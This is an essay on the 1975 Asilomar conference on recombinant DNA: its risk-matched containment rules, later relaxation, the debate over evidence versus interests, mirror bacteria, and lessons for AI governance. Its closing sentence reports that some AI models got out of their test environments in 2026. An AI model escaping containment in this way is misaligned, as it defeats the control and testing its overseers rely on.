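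The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment, from a laboratory where nobody eats or smokes to one with air locks and compulsory showers. It also lists experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. The rules were to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more. An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended.

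### What the organizers left off the agenda

The Asilomar organizers ruled out discussion of biological weapons. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew many participants were worried about weapons, but expected the subject to provoke alarmist reactions. The reason they gave was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union, which had signed that treaty and sent five scientists to Asilomar, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time.

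Social effects got little more attention. The summary statement has one sentence on the "serious problems" that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause. Geneticists and molecular biologists signed an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, arguing that their profession couldn't regulate the technology wisely by itself. The organizers handed out copies, but the participants never formally discussed it. The French participant Philippe Kourilsky later regretted that there were no ecologists "with a global point of view".

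One of the few non-scientists at the 1975 meeting reconvened many of its leaders 25 years later. They and the historians and ethicists who joined them agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organizers deliberately narrowed the questions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). That is a reasonable defence of the narrow agenda, since 150 biologists were unlikely to resolve questions about the future of germ warfare in three and a half days.

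The narrowing was still boundary-work. It turned a question about what people might do with a new power over living things into one about laboratory technique, which biologists were the obvious people to answer. Once the danger was defined as a microbe escaping by accident, evidence that escaped microbes would die could count as ending it, whatever governments or companies planned to do with recombinant DNA.

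### Cambridge and Congress

On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so much that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quoted a passage from the guidelines in which the NIH acknowledged that, until there were firm experimental data, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

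That same day, residents and scientists argued in front of television cameras at a heated meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci opposed it. The city council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study the matter. After hearing experts on both sides for months, the board recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council wrote these into a city ordinance in February 1977. These non-specialists reached a conclusion quite close to the scientists' own, but they shared the biologists' focus on laboratory safety and weren't asked whether genetic engineering was desirable.

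Some members of Congress wanted stronger measures. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Biologists lobbied hard against such laws, and none of the bills passed. The National Library of Medicine attributes their failure to divisions within Congress, where some members wanted tough penalties and others trusted scientists or local governments.

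The NIH then relaxed its rules. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for experiments with *E. coli*. That September the NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain. By about 1982 local institutions were responsible for most of the remaining oversight.

### The evidence that reduced concern

One explanation for the relaxation is that biologists learned the danger was small. At an important workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed what they knew about K-12. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost much of what a bacterium needs to live in people. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, reported to Fredrickson that participants had unanimously agreed that inserting foreign DNA couldn't turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

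The Falmouth workshop assembled good evidence against one step in the feared accident, though it ran no tests itself. The evidence was less conclusive about another route, in which K-12 passes its plasmid to hardier gut bacteria before dying. Participants thought this improbable and recommended more research on it.

Some of the reassuring evidence also predated the alarm. Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that one of the working groups had made the relevant calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published four months before Falmouth, argued that evolution and epidemiology already offered "a good deal of pertinent information". The change in 1977 was partly in who assessed the evidence.

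Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH ran the most direct experiment with their colleagues. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount of working virus would show up as an infection. Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected. But when the team injected mice with some other recombinant forms, which carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, a few infections occurred, though far fewer than the virus itself would have caused.

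The polyoma experiment showed that a virus's genes were much less infectious when put into bacteria. It covered one virus in one species, and it tested for infection, not for cancer years later. It also couldn't show what would happen with genes for toxins or hormones, which can do harm without rebuilding a virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the injected mice demonstrated a new route of infection. Other tests also had mixed results, including one in which crippled bacteria survived in human volunteers better than their designers had predicted.

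By the time Congress was debating its bills, researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm, but this ruled out only fairly large risks. If each investigation had a 1% chance of causing noticeable harm, the chance of completing 250 without any would still be about 8% (0.99^250). A risk of nearly 1% per investigation could therefore have gone unnoticed. The researchers had also been following strict rules and avoiding the experiments they feared most. Far better evidence came only in the decades after 1978, from many more experiments under looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a 2008 passage in which Berg wrote that none had endangered public health.

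### The interests that reduced concern

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that controls rose and fell through "the exertion of social interests", including those of scientists, governments and genetic engineering firms, and not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board and later on the NIH's advisory committee, traced in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how scientists had narrowed the problem to little more than whether *E. coli* K-12 could start an epidemic. A favourable answer to that question then reassured people about many others.

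The handling of the Falmouth results supports the claim that biologists played down the danger. Gorbach's letter is dated 14 July 1977, and ten days later *The New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All". The full proceedings, including the participants' reservations, didn't appear until 1978. Meanwhile, some of the biologists behind the 1974 letter were drafting statements in which they called their earlier fears exaggerated and immediately added that legislation would obstruct research.

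Britain offers a rough comparison. Trade unions representing laboratory workers had seats on its advisory committee but not on any American one, and between 1976 and 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After that, worries about international competition grew and the two countries' rules became similar again. Both governments had the same scientific evidence, so that evidence alone can't have determined the rules.

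However, biologists already had an interest in avoiding regulation in 1974, when they stopped their own experiments and invited the attention of governments. An explanation based on interests has to account for why they behaved so differently three years later. Wright and Krimsky can answer that biologists had more at stake by 1977. Federal inspectors had become a real prospect, and that year researchers got bacteria to make a human hormone, somatostatin, which suggested that gene splicing would be profitable. This answer fits the timing well, but the Falmouth meeting fits it equally well, and biologists who sincerely changed their minds would also have opposed Kennedy's bill.

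The evidence was probably enough to justify easing the rules for K-12. Biologists' interests better explain why a finding about one feeble strain so quickly became a general reassurance, and why few of its advocates dwelt on the remaining gaps in the evidence. The absence of disasters since then suggests that they were right about ordinary laboratory work, but it doesn't show how carefully they judged the evidence in 1977.

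### Mirror life and the 2025 anniversary

Biologists have since raised another danger in their own field. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that it might escape many of the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, because immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognize and break down molecules by their shape. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

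The authors included Nobel laureates and researchers such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards mirror cells but stopped. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

The warning about mirror bacteria closely resembles the 1974 letter, and scientists took it seriously at once for much the same reasons. It was also easier to heed, because it described mirror bacteria as at least a decade away and no company depended on making them. The evidence for the danger is indirect. It comes from mirror molecules and from what is known about immunity, and a direct test would require making the organism.

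In February 2025 about 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The agenda included mirror life, AI, and biological weapons, a subject that the organizers of the 1975 meeting had excluded.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who worry about AI have often pointed to Asilomar. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace that found several parallels with AI, including new kinds of risk that are complicated to reason about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues for regulating AI systems before companies deploy them, cites the meeting as a case of rapid progress under strict guidelines. This claim has some support. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee delayed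 research by two or three years at most.

The AI meetings held at the same site resembled the original less than their location implied. The 1975 meeting began with biologists' own fears, while the AAAI panel of 2009 responded to other people's fears, mostly with reassurance. Berg's group had also named two experiments that should be postponed, whereas the AI principles of 2017 recommended planning for catastrophic risks but didn't name any experiments to postpone.

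The open letters are a closer parallel, though their signatories had less power to carry them out. Berg could stop his own experiment and ask his peers to do the same. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter knew the technology as well as Berg knew his, but they couldn't decide what their companies would train, so they had to ask the government for help. Company heads can make that decision, but those who called for a pause in March 2023 didn't observe it themselves.

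The largest difference between recombinant DNA and AI is how the research is funded. Walters explains that in the 1970s most funding for recombinant DNA came from the federal government, so a researcher who ignored the guidelines risked losing it. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients without authorization in 1980 and lost NIH funding as a result. No agency has that power over AI companies that raise billions of dollars from investors. A government could pass a law to give an agency such power, but the biologists were trying to avoid legislation.

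Gene splicing also had no practical application in 1975, as the summary statement noted. Once patents and venture capital arrived, researchers became more secretive, and the South Seattle Emerald doubts that a meeting like Asilomar could succeed now that nearly everyone has a financial stake in the result. The historian Robin Scheffler points out in OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* that the Asilomar rules were meant for academic research and standards for the biotechnology industry came later. That later period is a better comparison for AI. Walters describes how companies such as Genentech voluntarily submitted their plans to the NIH's committee, whose members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. Outside evaluators of AI companies face similar disputes over what they may publish.

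AI companies have borrowed the idea of matching containment to risk. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy loosely on those for biological laboratories. But the company assesses its own models and can rewrite its policy, whereas the NIH set the levels for laboratories it funded. Biologists could test a crippled strain by counting how many bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no comparably simple way to measure whether a model would stay under control. In 2026, some of their models got out of their test environments.
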